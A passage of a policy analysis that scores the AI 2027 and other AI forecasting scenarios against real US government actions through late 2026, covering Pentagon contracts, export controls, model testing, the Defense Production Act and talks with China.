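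The scenario's prediction about contracts was largely accurate, although the Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 and May 2026 came earlier and less quietly than the expansion it describes. The ten months between the two rounds of agreements are reasonably consistent with the scenario's account of procurement rules slowing the work. The scenario has no equivalent of the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

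Export controls partly matched the scenarios. They limited China's access to chips, but the administration loosened them in December 2025, then tightened the rules on overseas datacenters in November 2026. AI 2027 includes only the tightening.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 predictions for 2025. It estimated that the quantities it had forecast were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on track. The 65% figure comes from measures such as benchmark scores, computing power and company finances. It doesn't cover government behavior, which the 2025 chapters barely describe. In those chapters, OpenBrain reassures the government about its Agent-1 model, but the scenario includes no response from officials.

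The project describes its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, partly because it could extrapolate trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. There is no similar trend to extrapolate for the White House. A good score for 2025 is therefore a reason to take the technical forecast seriously, but it is almost no evidence that the later chapters predict the government's behavior accurately.

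### Scoring by capability

Comparing dates can also mislead if AI progresses faster or slower than in the scenario. If an ability arrived a year early, a government could react exactly as predicted and still not match the scenario's dates. It therefore makes sense to also measure how long the government takes to respond after officials learn that a model has a particular ability.

Expert-level hacking is the best AI ability for comparing the scenarios with real events. In AI 2027, officials learn in February 2027 how well Agent-2 can hack. Real officials knew about Anthropic's Mythos model by February 2026. The two models are not identical, but officials concluded from each that AI had become a serious cybersecurity issue.

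| Months after officials learn of the model | AI 2027, from February 2027 | In reality, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stricter security terms for OpenBrain; theft of Agent-2; cyberattacks on DeepCent | No known public measure in response to Mythos |
| 3 | Security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models | Testing agreements with three more developers |
| 4 | No new measure described | The June order; export controls that take Mythos and Fable off the market |
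| 6 | Chip restrictions, wiretaps and a plan to take rivals' datacenters | A finished but unpublished testing framework |
| 8 | The Oversight Committee | The voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force |

On this clock, the real government took longer than the fictional one to respond, but after eight months both had set up a new arrangement for dealing with the labs. The match in timing could easily be a coincidence, since the summer's agent incidents contributed a lot to the accord and the task force. The two governments' actions are more informative than their timing. The fictional government protects OpenBrain's secrets and later gains a say in its research, while real officials mostly tried to find out what models could do before other people got them.

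One likely reason is that OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself. Anthropic, by contrast, announced Mythos in April and gave it to selected partners to help them strengthen their defenses, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, so officials had a release to worry about. Another likely reason is the theft, which gives the fictional President an obvious motive to secure the company. No government or lab has confirmed a comparable theft.

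The result also depends on which AI ability is used to compare the timelines. The hacking ability arrived about a year earlier than in AI 2027. If everything in the scenario moved at 65% of the predicted pace from its publication in April 2025, the February 2027 briefing would fall in February 2028, 34 months after publication instead of 22 (22 / 0.65 ≈ 34). Agent-2 also triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, and nobody has shown that a real model does that. How officials would respond to such a model remains untested on either timeline.

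### The assumptions compared

The table considers both the scenario's date and the conditions it describes. "Not yet testable" means that the date is in the future and the conditions haven't occurred early.

| Assumption | What the scenario says | What had happened by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passivity | In AI 2027, no official helps run or slow down research before October 2027 | Officials tested models and restricted some releases, but left research to the labs | Borne out so far for research, contradicted for releases |
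| Secrecy | Only a few dozen officials know everything Agent-2 can do, and Congress and the public are in the dark | Anthropic announced Mythos; the government kept its own testing framework secret | Contradicted for Mythos, not yet testable for a secret internal model |
| Contracts | The Pentagon expands its work with OpenBrain in late 2026, slowed by procurement | Agreements from July 2025, classified networks from May 2026 | Borne out, earlier than predicted |
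| Clearances | Everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs one from mid-2027, after a theft | No publicly known rule of this kind, and no confirmed theft | Not yet testable |
| Joint committee | Officials and executives govern OpenBrain together from October 2027 | The accord relies on committees of the companies' own boards | Not yet testable |
| Compulsion | The President uses the DPA against five labs in November 2027 | Compulsory reports until January 2025, a DPA threat against Anthropic, export controls on its models | Not yet testable |
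| Talks with China | In AI 2027, diplomats start to consider an arms-control treaty in August 2027; a treaty follows in one ending | Talks in 2024, then a dialogue and a planned incident channel in 2026 | Contradicted on when talks begin, not yet testable on a treaty |
| Government project | In Situational Awareness, one is under way by 2027 or 2028 | No program meets the definition | Not yet testable |

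The export controls on Mythos and Fable left Anthropic free to decide whether to keep training new models. AI 2027 requires only that much government passivity for its story to reach September 2027. A critic could still reasonably count the controls as interference with a lab, since a company that can't sell a model has less money for research.

The evidence on compulsion also supports the scenario less than the verdict in that row suggests. The government had used the DPA on AI labs in a mild form before the scenario was written, and gave it up. In 2026 it threatened Anthropic with the Act but settled for a procurement ban and export controls, which suggests that officials will look for alternatives before they use the Act.

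In Laine's scenario, the State Department refuses to pass safety findings to Chinese labs in about 2027, so this can't be scored yet. The real administration has announced the opposite intention, since Bessent wants to exchange testing methods. But sharing a method for testing models is easier than sharing a lab's findings about its own models, and the countries have not publicly reported exchanging either.

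### What the scenarios left out

None of the four scenarios describes a President undoing his predecessor's AI policy. Only Aschenbrenner could have predicted the January 2025 revocation, because the others published after it. He wrote in June 2024, five months before an election, when labs had to report information about their training runs. He expected government involvement to grow with the technology, but in 2025 labs no longer had to report this information.

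All four scenarios could have predicted the second change. By mid-2026, an administration that took office opposing Biden's safety measures was running classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and had pulled an American company's models off the market. AI 2027 comes close, since its President tightens security in response to a model that can hack, but he never changes his mind about supervising releases.

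Agencies' work changed less than White House policy did. The AI Safety Institute was renamed, but its staff kept testing models with some of the same companies while the President's policy moved in both directions. A scenario that followed the agencies might have predicted this continuity better than one that followed the President. But the compulsory reports ended, and no agency could continue them on its own.

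The scenarios also missed several disputes and role reversals. The Pentagon excluded a leading American lab from its supply chain while other agencies wanted the lab's best model. The heads of two frontier labs asked for a slower pace, and the President refused. On September 29 he ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the Air Force Materiel Command already has a "data and super intelligence officer", according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The same order calls for a proposed federal definition of the term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.
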